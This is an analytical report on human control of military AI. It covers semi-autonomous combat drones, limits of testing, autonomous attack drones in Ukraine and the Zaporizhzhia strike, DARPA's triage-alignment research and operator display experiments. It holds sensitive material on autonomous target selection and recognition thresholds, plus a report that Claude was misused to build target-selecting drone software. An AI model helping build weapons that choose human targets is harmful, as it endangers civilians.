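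On 26 October Hivemind flew several of the aircraft in formation and practised tactics against targets beyond visual range. UA.News' *US Air Force semi-autonomous drones fly in formation for the first time*, relaying a Defense News report, adds that Shield AI expects the Air Force eventually to fly a mission, update the software overnight and fly again the next day. An update could change anything from a formation to the policy. Public accounts do not make clear which behaviours a squadron could adjust and which only the supplier could change.

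The Air Force has begun testing the aircraft with missiles. In July 2026 a Fury fired an inert AIM-120 air-to-air missile at a simulated target. In November a Vengeance fired an AIM-120 from its internal weapons bay at a digital target, according to Stassis (2026) in *YFQ-42A Vengeance becomes first CCA to fire air-to-air munition*. Earlier flights with inert weapons had checked that "operator commands were executed precisely by the platform", according to an Air Force statement quoted by Rogoway (2026) in *YFQ-42A Vengeance Fires Its First Missile*.

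That wording suggests that a person orders the shot, but leaves unclear exactly what the person decides. An operator might approve one missile against one identified aircraft. Or the operator might approve attacks on any hostile aircraft in an area for the next ten minutes, and the software would choose among them. Under the definitions used here, the aircraft would be semi-autonomous in the first case and autonomous in the second. Officials' labels don't show which case applies, since the Air Force describes the aircraft as semi-autonomous while its secretary, Troy Meink, has called them "autonomous fighters".

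### What testing can establish

Tests can show how often a learned policy fails, even if nobody understands how it works. But a short record without failures is weak evidence that the policy is reliable. If a system fails with probability *p* each time, the chance of *n* successes in a row is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The table gives the failure rate at which a perfect record would have a 5% chance of occurring. Such a record is evidence against higher rates but can't rule out lower ones.

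| Record without a failure | Number of trials | Failure rate that remains plausible |
|---|---|---|
| Heron's simulated fights against the pilot | 5 | Up to 45% |
| Safety monitor's test points | 14 | Up to 19% |
| X-62A flights without a safety pilot taking over | 21 | Up to 13% |
| Hypothetical test series | 3,000 | Up to 0.1% |

These are upper limits, and the true rates may be far lower. The calculation also assumes that the trials were independent and that the system stayed the same, but the X-62A team kept changing the software. The Air Force Research Laboratory's claim that the flights proved AI can be used safely in aerospace is therefore too broad. The flights better support Hefron's narrower claim that a careful team can test such agents safely.

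Simulation can supply thousands of trials, but their results are only as reliable as the simulation and can even depend on the computer used. Pope and colleagues ran identical policies with identical inputs on different types of graphics processor, and the outputs differed by about a millionth. Over a fight with 50 decisions a second, these differences sometimes grew large enough to turn a win into a loss, so the team trained its policies on rounded numbers. The team could measure how often its agent won, but the outcome of a single fight could depend on a difference too small for anyone to notice.

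An agent's success rate also depends on its opponents. Lockheed's agent trained against thirty different opponents as well as copies of itself, yet it won only 4 of its 20 fights with Heron's agent. A real enemy would look for tactics that an agent handles badly and use them repeatedly, so the agent could win much less often in war than in tests.

The type of fight may also change. *A survey of air combat behavior modeling using machine learning* (2024) finds that dogfighting is the most common task in this research, although most air combat now happens beyond visual range. Much of the outcome at that range depends on decisions about when to use the radar and when to fire a missile. The X-62A's success at close range is weak evidence of how well a Collaborative Combat Aircraft would make those decisions.

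A policy still produces an action in conditions outside its training, and unlike a written order, it has no provision for exceptions unless engineers add one. Suppose an agent has always received its opponent's exact position, and then a real sensor loses track of the opponent and keeps sending the last known position. The agent may attack empty sky, with nothing in its output to indicate a problem. Engineers can train it with missing and false data, or add a separate check that the data are current, but only for problems they have thought of.

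Overnight updates would quickly make test results out of date. An update may change how a policy behaves in situations it was not meant to affect, so the old version's record is only partial evidence about the new one. The X-62A team could fly new agents within hours because the safety trip system and the pilots protected the aircraft from an agent's mistakes. An uncrewed fighter with live missiles also needs protection against attacking the wrong target, which an altitude limit can't provide. Before sending the aircraft out, a commander would need to know what had changed overnight, which tests the supplier had repeated on the new version, and whether those tests covered the coming mission.

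## Attack drones in Ukraine: choosing the area and target type before launch

A crew that launches a drone with no radio link can't call it back or see what it attacks, so the crew has to make every decision before launch. Russia and Ukraine are both testing drones that choose their own targets without a radio link. The two best-known cases are a Ukrainian test near Bakhmut and a Russian strike on a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia, but there is little public evidence about either.

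### How the choice of target moved to the drone

A pilot normally flies a small attack drone by radio, watching video from its camera and steering it into the target. The enemy can jam the link by transmitting noise on the same frequencies. A radio signal weakens with the square of distance, so jamming works best near the target, where the pilot is far away and the jammer is close. If the pilot is 10 km from the drone and an equally powerful jammer is 500 m from it, the noise at the drone is 400 times as strong as the pilot's signal.

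With lock-on, the pilot marks a target on the video, and software on the drone tracks it and steers towards it over the last stretch of the flight, even if the link fails. A person has still chosen the target, so the drone is semi-autonomous. Until now, lock-on has been the only large-scale use of machine vision, according to Meduza's *NYT* (2026), which summarises a New York Times investigation.

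Jamming also disrupts satellite navigation. Ukrainian intelligence believes that a Russian drone, the V2U, navigates instead by comparing its camera's view with stored photographs of the terrain, according to International Business Times' *Russian Drone Guided Entirely by AI Killed Three Ukrainians*. Such a drone can reach a chosen place without any outside signal. If its software also recognises types of object, it can search the place for an object of one of those types and attack it.

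| Method | What a person decides | What the drone decides | What jamming can interrupt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remote piloting | Target, path and moment of attack | Nothing about the target | The whole flight |
| Lock-on | Target | Path over the last stretch | The flight until lock-on |
| Onboard selection | Area and type of target | Which object to attack, and when | Satellite navigation, if the drone uses it |

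Lock-on and onboard target selection can use the same camera and computer, so switching from the first to the second may need little new hardware. But with onboard selection, the drone selects the target, which makes it an autonomous weapon.

### The test near Bakhmut

In a New Scientist interview published in June 2026, Alexander Kokhanovskyy, who runs the Ukrainian drone maker Aero Center, described a test carried out about two years earlier during a Ukrainian counteroffensive. Ten quadcopters flew several kilometres to a designated area near Bakhmut and Chasiv Yar, then switched to a "Terminator mode" in which they found and attacked targets by themselves, according to SOFX's *Ukraine's AI-Powered Terminator Drones Made First Killings Without Human Control*. Their crews had no link to the drones and no video. "Everything it sees will be killed," Kokhanovskyy said, as quoted in Tom's Hardware's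 *Ukraine used ten AI-controlled ‘Terminator’ drones to kill Russian soldiers* (2026). Piloted drones later inspected the area and found "a couple of soldiers, one truck".

Kokhanovskyy's statements are the only evidence for these deaths, according to UNITED24 Media's *Should Ukraine Have to Justify Its Use of Battlefield AI?*. Nobody has released footage of the attack, according to *Автономний український дрон таємно знищував російських солдатів*, from the Ukrainian news outlet 24 Канал. Kokhanovskyy also has an interest in the subject. He wants Ukraine to relax its rules and is building a battery of 64 autonomous interceptor drones, according to Small Wars Journal's *Line Crossed?* (2026), which qualifies its report of the deaths with "if true".

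Even if his account is accurate, the inspection could not establish much. Other weapons were presumably hitting the same ground during a counteroffensive, and a body doesn't show which weapon killed the soldier. The inspection also doesn't account for most of the ten drones. Several may have hit the same truck, and others may have crashed or attacked something their software misidentified as a target.

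At launch the crew could know the boundaries of the area, roughly how long the drones could fly, and what earlier reconnaissance had seen there, but not who would be there when the drones arrived. A wounded soldier, a soldier trying to surrender, a remaining villager, or Ukrainian troops who had advanced faster than planned would all have counted as part of "everything".

One academic who spoke to New Scientist read too much into a single trial by concluding that it must have shown that keeping people involved is militarily better. 24 Канал attributes the lack of a follow-up to Ukraine's rules, not to poor results. The defence ministry requires a person to verify the target in the final stage. In the same report, Major Danylo Polozhukhno of a Ukrainian drone regiment says that "we" do not use drones that select and hit targets without an operator. Meduza reports that Mykhailo Fedorov, a former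 defence minister, has described Ukrainian tests in Crimea of systems that select targets independently. The two statements are compatible if Polozhukhno meant only his own regiment or did not count tests as use.

### The deaths in Zaporizhzhia

On the afternoon of 6 July 2026 a Russian drone exploded at a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia, a city close to the front line. The regional governor reported two people dead and nine injured, including an eight-year-old boy, according to prm.ua's *In Zaporizhia, a Russian drone attacked a gas station*. The death toll later rose to three. Those killed were a 19-year-old student and two men.

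In August The New York Times reported that Ukrainian officers, drone experts and investigators believed the drone had chosen its own target. In their account, operators programmed it to fly to that petrol station, where its software was to pick the exact object to hit, probably propane tanks. It hit the wall of a neighbouring building instead, according to *Rosja testuje nową broń AI. Są pierwsze ofiary*, an article in the Polish newspaper Rzeczpospolita.

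| Claim | Evidence | How firm it is |
|---|---|---|
| A Russian drone killed three civilians | Ukrainian officials and photographs of the aftermath | Established |
| Some Russian drones of this type, the Molniya, carry Nvidia computers | Reporters photographed two, and Nvidia recognised its product | Established |
| Nobody was controlling this drone by radio | Ukrainian officials detected no signals from its group and found no antennas in the wreckage | Likely, but from one side in the war |
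| Its software was to choose the final target | Ukrainian experts' reading of code from a recovered computer | Alleged, with specific evidence |
| It was aiming at propane tanks | Inference from the target types in the code | Probable at most |

The missing antennas do not show that the drone chose its own target, because, as Rzeczpospolita notes, a drone without an antenna could be following a programmed route. The computer might have been there only for navigation. The claim that the drone chose its target therefore depends mainly on the code, which Ukrainian experts could read because the computer was not encrypted.

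The Ukrainian account also depends on how similar the drones were. The two that reporters examined had failed to explode, and the Times did not show the wreckage of the one that killed the three civilians. Other finds make the account more plausible. Digi24's *O dronă rusă de tip „Molniya”, utilizată în atacul asupra Ucrainei* reports that Serhii Beskrestnov, an adviser to Ukraine's defence minister, had already described a Molniya with only a camera and a computer, an arrangement he had previously seen only in the V2U. Kateryna Bondar, an analyst at the Center for Strategic and International Studies in Washington, said that if the findings held up, these would be the first documented civilian deaths from a Russian drone with such a system.

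In September 2026 the AI company Anthropic announced that it had stopped a Russian group from using its Claude model to develop an autonomous swarm of attack drones, according to The Insider's *Anthropic says it disrupted a Russia-based operation* (2026). Tom's Hardware's *Russian freelancers use Claude to program autonomous combat drone swarm* reports that the software was meant to select targets, including people, and order detonation without a human decision. Anthropic judged that the developers were freelancers, not a Russian state body, and it is unclear whether they ever tested their work in the field. *AI Is Killing Autonomously. Time for New Rules* (Castellanos-Jankiewicz, 2026) links its mention of the three deaths in the strike to a news briefing whose headline concerns this software, but that isn't evidence that the software was on the drone.

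Even if the Ukrainian account is entirely accurate, "fully autonomous" may be the wrong label, because the operators chose the petrol station and left the drone to choose an object within it. The Pentagon classes the CBU-105 and its skeets as semi-autonomous for similar reasons. The Bakhmut drones are a clearer case of full autonomy, since they reportedly searched an area for anything they could find.

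According to Castellanos-Jankiewicz, the drone in Zaporizhzhia failed to clear a building and exploded near sheltering civilians, so the software may not have misidentified anything. Perfect recognition of propane tanks would not have prevented that explosion or made a city petrol station safe to attack.

### What people can set before launch

The crew of such a drone could set at least four things. The area is where the drone must stay while searching. The time limit is when it must stop, and someone also has to decide whether it then lands, returns or destroys itself. The target class is the type of object it may attack, and the confidence threshold is how closely an object must match that type.

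A crew could change the area, the time limit or the threshold minutes before launch. A target class, such as "military truck", takes much longer to prepare because developers have to train the software on thousands of images. In March 2026 Ukraine's government agreed to let arms manufacturers train their models on photographs and video from the front, according to UNN's *The Cabinet of Ministers allowed training AI for drones on combat data*. A commander can switch off the class "military truck" but can't easily redefine it, and may not know which trucks were in the training images.

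The recognition software gives each object a score between 0 and 1, and the drone attacks only if the score exceeds the threshold. A score of 0.9 does not necessarily mean a 90% chance that the identification is correct. The effect of the threshold is easier to see in a hypothetical area with 10 military trucks and 1,000 other objects of similar size, such as vans, farm trailers and wrecks.

| Threshold | Trucks recognised | Trucks missed | Other objects mistaken for trucks | Share of apparent targets that are false |
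|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 6 | 4 | 2 | 25% |
| 0.7 | 8 | 2 | 10 | 56% |
| 0.5 | 9 | 1 | 50 | 85% |

Lowering the threshold from 0.9 to 0.5 finds three more trucks but adds 48 false targets. A drone that explodes on impact can attack only once. If it encounters the objects in random order and attacks the first apparent target, the last column also gives its chance of attacking a false target.

As with Patriot's missile symbols, the result depends heavily on how rare real targets are. Suppose a share *p* of the objects are real targets, and the software recognises a share *d* of those and mistakes a share *m* of the others. Then

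share of apparent targets that are false = (1 − *p*)*m* / [*pd* + (1 − *p*)*m*]

At a threshold of 0.7, *d* is 80% and *m* is 1%. On a supply road with 500 military trucks and 500 other objects, the same software at the same threshold would find 400 trucks and mistake 5 other objects for trucks, so only about 1% of its apparent targets would be false. A supplier could truthfully quote the same test results for both places. To choose a threshold, a commander also needs an estimate of how many harmless objects in the area look like the target.

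### LOCAAS and the size of the search

The Pentagon faced a similar problem with LOCAAS, a munition meant to hunt missile launchers but never fielded. According to Work, LOCAAS could fly up to 70 miles and then search a 62-square-mile box, or search a larger box closer to its launch point, and it attacked only objects that matched a library of approved targets.

A calculation, again with invented numbers, shows why officials feared a wider search. Suppose each square mile contains ten objects that resemble a launcher, and the software mistakes one in a thousand of them for the real thing. Searching one square mile then has about a 1% chance of producing at least one false target. Searching 62 square miles with the same software has about a 46% chance.

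The more time passes after a launcher is seen, the larger the area it could be in. A launcher that drives off at 30 km/h could be anywhere within 5 km after ten minutes, a circle of about 80 square kilometres. After twenty minutes the circle covers more than 300 square kilometres, because doubling the time quadruples the area. The LOCAAS box was about 160 square kilometres, so within a quarter of an hour a launcher seen at its centre could have left it and civilians could have driven in.

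Pentagon leaders rejected LOCAAS even though its library held only particular kinds of target, a much narrower set than "everything it sees". But the Bakhmut drones had only a few kilometres to fly, and if they searched a short strip of front line that civilians had left, the danger to bystanders may have been smaller. A data link could have let an operator check what LOCAAS had found, but it would be less useful in Ukraine, where jamming is a main reason for operating drones without one. Limits on area and duration, which governments have discussed at the UN, work whether or not anyone can communicate with the drone.

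### Is knowledge at launch enough?

The military case for these drones is that jamming can cut the link before a pilot chooses a target. The only practical options may then be a drone that selects its own target or no attack at all. Ukraine is also fighting for its survival, and Andrew Hoskins, who studies AI and war at the University of Edinburgh, told UNITED24 Media that a country facing such a threat "will use whatever means possible". This explains why Ukraine might use such drones, but it doesn't settle whether a particular launch is justified.

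Supporters can also point out that people often misidentify targets. Work cites an analysis of the war in Afghanistan which found that misidentification led to about half of the civilian casualties that US forces caused, and that human operators made most of those mistakes. Better recognition software could reduce such errors. But comparing drones with human operators requires error rates from similar settings, and neither army has published any for its drones.

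Interceptor drones are easier to justify because they hunt other drones in the air, where they are unlikely to encounter civilians. UNITED24 Media reports success rates of up to 95% for AI-assisted Ukrainian interceptors. Ukraine's rules still require a person to confirm these attacks, so the figure is better evidence for AI guidance than for letting the drone choose its target.

The objection is that the people who launch such a drone know too little about what it will hit. Castellanos-Jankiewicz writes that the Zaporizhzhia operators "selected a target category, not a victim". He points out that the law requires attackers to verify their targets, and that the software has learned what a type of target looks like, but not from the actual object it attacks. A searching drone may attack many minutes after launch, at a place nobody picked. A gun crew also loses control of a shell once it fires,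 but the shell soon lands where someone chose to aim it.

Hoskins doubts that a live link would help much, because operators are under pressure to defer to a fast machine. The experience of Patriot crews in 2003 partly supports him. But a live link lets a drone pilot see things the software was never trained to notice, such as a child beside a truck, and may give the pilot several seconds to turn the drone away.

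It also makes later investigation harder. A drone that explodes as intended destroys its own record, and Castellanos-Jankiewicz argues that nobody can verify what such drones saw or targeted, even after the strike. He overstates this slightly, since investigators in Zaporizhzhia learned a good deal from drones that failed to explode. But an army can't rely on duds to check whether its weapons are working as intended.

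He also thinks a commander is unlikely to be prosecuted if a system unforeseeably kills someone while nobody can observe it. That may be true of a drone that flies into a village its crew believed empty. It is less convincing for Zaporizhzhia, where, if the Ukrainian account is right, the operators sent an explosive drone to a city petrol station in the afternoon and could have foreseen, even without a video link, that people would be there.

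## DARPA's In the Moment: fitting an algorithm to a commander's priorities

In the Moment is a research programme about medical triage (deciding whom to treat first), not weapons. DARPA announced it in March 2022 to study situations that have no single right answer and in which experienced leaders might decide differently. The settings in the earlier cases, such as a drone's search area or an Aegis doctrine statement, limit what a machine may do but don't specify how it should choose among the options that remain. In the Moment tests whether researchers can measure how a particular person makes such choices and then set an algorithm to choose the same way.

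The algorithm is meant to make decisions without human involvement. The programme announcement, quoted in Drexel University's *Drexel Joins DARPA Effort to Develop AI Algorithm*, refers to "human off-the-loop decision-making in difficult domains". People would therefore have to trust the algorithm before it acts. Turek's *DARPA’s In the Moment (ITM) Program* defines trust as a person's willingness to delegate a difficult decision to an algorithm.

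### Measuring how a person decides

In DARPA's *HR0011SB20254-10 Predictive Architectures for Decision-Making (PPADM) Frequently Asked Questions* (2025), a decision-maker attribute is something other than competence that shapes an expert's difficult decisions. Examples include the expert's values and how much information the expert needs before deciding. DARPA has no fixed list of attributes, and its research teams have tried many. The programme's evaluation team, whose results appear in McVay, de Visser and colleagues' *Context-specific Pluralistic AI Alignment in Military Medical Decision Making*, settled on four:

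- merit focus: how far a medic favours patients who were not to blame for what happened
- affiliation focus: how far a medic favours patients from the same unit
- personal safety: how far medics put their own safety first
- search or stay: whether a medic looks for more casualties or keeps treating the current one

Researchers measure an attribute by giving people hypothetical cases that force a trade-off. *Modeling Human Decision Attributes to Enhance AI Trustworthiness* (Cohn, Bixler and colleagues, 2025) describes a question with two casualties and five possible actions. People who prioritize saving the most lives tend to choose the patient more likely to survive, while others choose the one in greater danger.

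An online experiment gives some reason to use scenario questions rather than ask people to write down their priorities, although it tested choices between lotteries, which are very different from triage. *Should I State or Should I Show?* (Ellis and Huang, 2026) found that an AI agent predicted people's choices better from their earlier choices than from their written instructions.

Cohn and colleagues record each person's answers as a distribution. One number would hide the difference between a medic who always takes the middle course and one who swings between extremes. To compare a person's distribution *P* with an algorithm's distribution *Q*, they use a measure called Jensen–Shannon divergence. If *M* is the average of *P* and *Q*, the divergence is

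½ Σ *P* log₂(*P*/*M*) + ½ Σ *Q* log₂(*Q*/*M*)

The divergence is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions that don't overlap, so a lower value means a closer match. Suppose a medic takes the option that saves the most lives in 80% of cases. An algorithm that takes it in 60% of cases has a divergence of about 0.03, and one that takes it in 20% has a divergence of about 0.28.

This kind of score compares overall patterns, not individual decisions. If the medic took one option in 80% of cases, an algorithm that also took it in 80% of cases would have a divergence of 0. But the two could still disagree in up to 40% of cases if they made their exceptions for different patients.

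### Two casualties, two profiles

In *Ethical, Explainable AI in Action*, Kitware, one of DARPA's contractors, explains how it steers its algorithm. A large language model rates how strongly each option expresses each attribute, and a simple calculation then picks the option closest to a target profile. *Algorithmic Decision-Making in Difficult Scenarios* describes another approach, which reasons from earlier cases and the decision-maker's personal traits.

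In the following invented example, a lorry crash injures two soldiers equally badly, and a medic can treat only one at a time. The driver belongs to the medic's unit and caused the crash by racing. The rescuer belongs to another unit and got hurt pulling people from the wreck. Profile A has a target of 0.8 for merit focus and 0.4 for affiliation focus. Profile B has the reverse, 0.4 and 0.8. The distance between an option and a profile is

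√[(merit rating − merit target)² + (affiliation rating − affiliation target)²]

| Option | Merit rating | Affiliation rating | Distance from profile A | Distance from profile B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Treat the driver first | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.78 | 0.22 |
| Treat the rescuer first | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.14 | 0.71 |

The algorithm selects the rescuer for treatment first under profile A and the driver first under profile B. According to *Steerable Pluralism* (2025), the model can compute its ratings once and reuse them for any target profile. A commander could therefore change the profile in seconds, whereas changing an air combat agent's reward weights means retraining it.

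The calculation can also give odd results. With targets of 0.5 for merit and 0.6 for affiliation, the driver is closer than the rescuer (0.42 against 0.50), so the algorithm picks the driver for treatment first. If the rescuer had been less heroic, with a merit rating of 0.7, the rescuer's distance would fall to 0.36 and the algorithm would pick the rescuer instead. Few medics would accept that reasoning. Kitware's formula may differ from this one, but any method that looks for the closest match can penalise an option for having too much of a good quality.

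### How well the steering works

*Language Models are Alignable Decision-Makers* (Hu, Ray and colleagues, 2024) presents 62 triage scenarios covering six attributes, including fairness, risk aversion and following protocol. Each choice showed a high or low value of an attribute. The researchers described the attribute to a language model, told it which value to aim for, and counted how often it made the matching choice.

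They also tried repeated sampling. The model answered each question five times with the wanted value and five times with the opposite value, and each answer given with the opposite value counted against the choice it selected. *ALIGN* (Ravichandran, Joy and colleagues, 2025) later tested newer models on the same scenarios without repeated sampling. The table shows average accuracy across high and low targets.

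| Model | Tested by | Instruction alone | With repeated sampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Falcon 7B | Hu and colleagues | 48% | 48% |
| Llama 2 7B | Hu and colleagues | 62% | 75% |
| Mistral 7B | Hu and colleagues | 69% | 83% |
| Llama 2 13B | Hu and colleagues | 78% | 85% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Ravichandran and colleagues | 66% | – |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Ravichandran and colleagues | 74% | – |
| Mistral 7B (later version) | Ravichandran and colleagues | 75% | – |
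| Qwen 2.5 32B | Ravichandran and colleagues | 75% | – |

A model with no target scores about 50%, because it gives the same answer whether the researchers want a high value or a low one. Falcon therefore failed completely. Kaleido-XXL, a model built to judge how values apply to actions, performed best in the 2025 tests. It averaged 83%, but scored only 50% on fairness. All these models are old by late-2026 standards, and newer ones may do better.

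The scenarios were also easy in that the link between each choice and its attribute was meant to be obvious, so a high score shows that a model can recognise a clear example. Only three scenarios tested protocol focus. Even a perfect score on all 62 scenarios would leave an error rate of up to about 5% plausible, by the calculation used earlier for the X-62A's flights.

The model's explanations are not a reliable guide to its choices either. In one scenario, an ambulance crew has already loaded an armed robber when it learns that the shop clerk he shot is in equally serious condition. Hu and colleagues told Llama 2 to value continuing care for current patients, and it chose to keep the robber in the ambulance. But its explanation also included the argument that nobody should judge a patient's worth, which concerns a different attribute.

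Kitware (2025) acknowledges that earlier methods based on language models lacked fine control and were affected by the models' biases, and presents its rating method as an improvement. McVay and colleagues report that aligned algorithms matched their targets significantly better than an unsteered one, both on each of the programme's four later attributes and on profiles taken from real participants that combined all four.

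### Do people delegate more readily to a match?

In the first structured experiment, Cohn and colleagues showed 32 people, including military medics, emergency doctors and paramedics, the decisions of anonymous decision-makers, without revealing that these were algorithms. The participants rated how much they trusted each one and whether they would delegate to it. A closer match between participant and algorithm did not significantly predict trust, whether the attribute was saving the most lives or preserving patients' quality of life. The researchers concluded that about 12 questions per attribute had been too few. Their early analysis had suggested that an accurate profile needed 30 to 50.

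For the next experiment, the team shortened the scenarios and added a score for the severity of each casualty's injuries. A closer match now predicted trust and delegation when the priority was saving the most lives. When the priority was quality of life, it did so only after the team rescored the same data with a method developed later. Trying several scoring methods makes a chance finding more likely, so the quality-of-life result needs to be tested in a new experiment.

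*AI Trust and Alignment in High-Stakes Decision-Making Environments* (Smith, Bedoya and colleagues, 2025) reports a study of 263 civilians with no medical training. After making a triage choice, each participant saw a simulated decision-maker make the same choice or the opposite one in a similar case. Agreement multiplied the odds of a higher trust rating by 1.87 (p = 0.02). For example, if half the ratings after a disagreement were above a given point on the scale, about 65% would be above it after an agreement. Showing participants an explanation made no statistically significant difference.

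The most relevant results come from McVay and colleagues, who analysed data from 64 military medical staff, most of them combat medics. They measured each participant's attributes, then showed them decisions by an algorithm that closely matched those attributes, one that matched them badly and one that had not been steered. The correlation between match and trust was 0.22 when the algorithms were matched on one attribute and 0.23 when they were matched on several. Differences in match accounted for only about 5% of the variation in trust.

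The effect on delegation was larger. When participants had to choose between the matched algorithm and the unsteered one, they chose the matched one 85% of the time. Each one-point rise in the alignment score multiplied the odds of that choice by 2.75.

The 85% figure comes from a choice between two algorithms, so it does not mean that participants would hand over 85% of their decisions. One Kitware account describes the programme's goal as raising the preference for matched algorithms over unsteered ones from 60% to 85%. Another, *Building AI That Humans Can Trust* (2026), describes it as raising the share of human decisions that people delegate to AI. McVay and colleagues' result supports only a claim about preference between algorithms.

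So far, this evidence comes from the programme's own contractors and evaluators. Britain's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory (Dstl) ran a trial with DARPA's tools in October 2025. The medics who took part learned only afterwards that they had been judging AI. Dstl's *Military medics trial AI for the battlefield*, published in March 2026, describes the trial but reports no results.

### Copied faults, misplaced trust and the law

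An algorithm matched to a person copies that person's faults as well as their judgement. In one of Ravichandran and colleagues' tests, a car injures a thief and a person who tried to stop him. When the algorithm had no priorities to match, it treated the thief first because his injuries were worse. When told to reward moral behaviour, it treated the other person first and gave "moral merit" as the reason. Hu and colleagues add that models may inherit biases from their training data, a possibility they did not fully investigate.

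DARPA answers that attributes apply only to decisions on which experts disagree, not to tasks with a clear right or wrong answer. This helps only if there is a way to tell the two apart. In the thief's case, many doctors would say that the worse injuries already determined the right answer. DARPA also speaks of matching algorithms to "trusted" people, but the delegation experiments mostly matched them to the participants themselves. The experiments therefore don't show how people would respond to an algorithm modelled on an expert the armed forces had chosen.

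Willingness to delegate does not show that a decision was right. In 2003, Patriot crews trusted a computer that had mistaken a friendly aircraft for a missile. DARPA recognises the difference, since it wants technology that people are willing to trust "and not be foolish to do so". But its experiments measured trust and delegation, not whether patients would have fared better. *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment* argues that a rational person deciding whether to delegate must consider an agent's values, the accuracy of its beliefs and the actions it can take. An algorithm that shares a medic's values exactly is still dangerous if it misjudges how badly a patient is bleeding.

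The law also limits which preferences a medic may act on. Under the First Geneva Convention, only urgent medical reasons can justify treating one wounded soldier before another. An algorithm with a high affiliation focus might treat a comrade before a more badly wounded prisoner, which would break that rule. The distance calculation would not prevent this, so a separate check would have to remove unlawful options first.

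Matching may also make it less clear who is responsible for a decision. *American public opinion on artificial intelligence in healthcare* reports concern that it is unclear who is morally to blame when an AI's triage decision leads to a death. If the algorithm uses a particular medic's profile, people may be tempted to blame that medic for a choice the medic never saw.

### What the use of force would require

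Cohn and colleagues suggest that their method might also apply to other areas, including rules of engagement. DARPA has moved into cyber defence, where Kitware's algorithms must balance confidentiality against keeping systems running. Neither shows that the method would suit decisions about attacking people.

An armed system would need legal limits that no profile could change. It would also need to identify targets reliably, because no profile can correct a mistaken label. In the earlier escort mission, a profile could reasonably affect only choices within those limits, such as how much danger to the merchant ship the escort should accept while it takes a closer look at a boat.

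Researchers would also have to show that officers' answers in calm conditions predict what they would do under attack. McVay and colleagues found that answers to scenario questions predicted behaviour in a virtual-reality mass-casualty exercise, including the order in which people treated patients. That is encouraging for triage, but the exercise involved no real danger and didn't test decisions about whom to attack, which differ from decisions about medical care.

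Commanders would also need to be able to predict what the algorithm will do. A profile of four numbers is much easier to read than a neural network or a long list of doctrine statements, but the algorithm's choices also depend on how the language model rates each option. Researchers could test this by showing officers a profile and counting how often they correctly predict the algorithm's choices in new cases. Cohn and colleagues' participants saw neither the attribute scores nor any explanation, so their willingness to delegate is weak evidence of whether they understood the algorithm.

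## Explanations and displays: what experiments show about operators' decisions

Researchers have tested whether explanations improve decisions by showing operators a machine's reasons and counting how often the operators accepted good advice and rejected bad advice. Fuller displays usually help people accept good advice. Results are mixed on whether they help people reject bad advice, which matters most when the advice is to attack.

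### What the system is doing, why, and what it expects

In 2014 Jessie Chen and colleagues at the US Army Research Laboratory proposed the situation awareness-based agent transparency model, or SAT. It borrows from a 1995 theory by Mica Endsley, in which a person becomes aware of a situation by noticing what is there, understanding what it means and predicting what will happen next. Chen's model describes what a display should show to help with each of these. The examples below are invented.

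| Level | What the display shows | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | What the system is doing and plans to do | Sending boat A to search the northern bay |
| 2 | Why | Boat A is the fastest, and its radar works in fog |
| 3 | What it expects, and how sure it is | Arrival in 12 minutes, but fog may slow it |

*Situation awareness-based agent transparency and human-autonomy teaming effectiveness* (Chen and colleagues, 2018) describes the levels as independent, so a display can include the third without the second. Chen's group suggested that an operator in a hurry may need only the plan and its expected result. *The Operationalisation of Agent Transparency and Evidence for Its Impact* (Bhaskara, 2017), a review for Australia's defence ministry, points out that nobody had tested this.

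### Accepting or rejecting a machine's plan

The best-known test of the model is *Intelligent Agent Transparency In Human-Agent Teaming For Multi-Uxv Management* (Mercado et al., 2016). College students directed a mixed group of unmanned vehicles in simulated missions. For each mission, a software agent recommended Plan A and offered Plan B as a second choice. Each student completed eight missions with each of three displays, and Plan A was wrong in three of every eight. The agent's mistakes came from outside information, such as intelligence reports or the commander's intent.

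The first display showed the basic plan, the second added reasons, and the third added uncertainty, with notes such as "It is uncertain how fog will affect speed". Bhaskara reports the acceptance and rejection rates for the second and third displays and their gains over the first. The other figures below are calculated from these.

| Display | Correct plans accepted | Wrong plans rejected | All choices that were right |
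|---|---|---|---|
| Plan only | 76% | 55% | 68% |
| Plan and reasons | 87% | 67% | 80% |
| Plan, reasons and uncertainty | 89% | 81% | 86% |

A student who always accepted Plan A would have been right 62.5% of the time, so students using the basic display did only slightly better than if they had always agreed. Adding reasons helped them accept good plans, and adding notes on uncertainty mainly helped them reject bad ones. Neither addition slowed them down or increased their workload. Even with the fullest display, they accepted about one wrong plan in five.

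The students could catch mistakes partly because they had information that the agent had not taken into account, and could notice what was missing once they saw its reasons. The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado had almost no independent information, so a fuller explanation of the computer's reasoning might have helped them less.

Later studies found drawbacks as well as benefits. Stowers and colleagues repeated the experiment with a changed display and separated predictions from uncertainty. Performance was again best with the most detail, but Chen and colleagues report that decisions took significantly longer. Helldin and colleagues studied a task closer to weapons use, in which people classified targets with the help of an automated classifier. Showing them the sensors' accuracy and uncertainty led to more correct classifications, but slowed their decisions and increased their workload.

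One added detail can undo the benefit of an explanation. Wright and colleagues had participants guide a convoy with help from an agent called RoboLeader, which sometimes recommended changing the route. When the agent gave a reason, such as dense fog ahead, participants accepted fewer bad recommendations. When it also gave the age of the report ("1 hour"), the improvement disappeared. Participants may not have known how to interpret an hour-old report of fog.

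Most of these participants were students or other novices, but some evidence comes from professionals. In *The Influence of Agent Transparency and Complexity on Situation Awareness*, van de Merwe, Mallam and colleagues tested 34 ship navigators with a system for avoiding collisions and groundings. Van de Merwe's dissertation, *Agent Transparency and Human Performance in Supervisory Control*, reports that transparency affected the navigators' awareness and performance but not their mental workload.

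### When explanations increase agreement

*Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* (2024) reports an experiment in which it was harder to help people reject wrong advice. In it, 131 students chose between two unmanned vehicles for each of 200 missions, with up to 25 seconds per decision. The software's advice was right 75% of the time. For half the missions, the display also showed how the software had scored each vehicle and which conditions it had considered.

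With the fuller display, students accepted more of the correct advice, reached correct decisions faster and reported less workload, but they did not reject more of the wrong advice. In each error, the software had either missed a condition or miscalculated its effect. Students could have caught these errors by comparing the software's graph with the map, but many apparently did not make the comparison.

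The experiment's title is still accurate, because researchers measure accuracy here as sensitivity, or how well people tell good advice from bad. If *H* is the share of correct advice that people accept and *F* is the share of wrong advice that they accept, then

sensitivity = z(*H*) − z(*F*)

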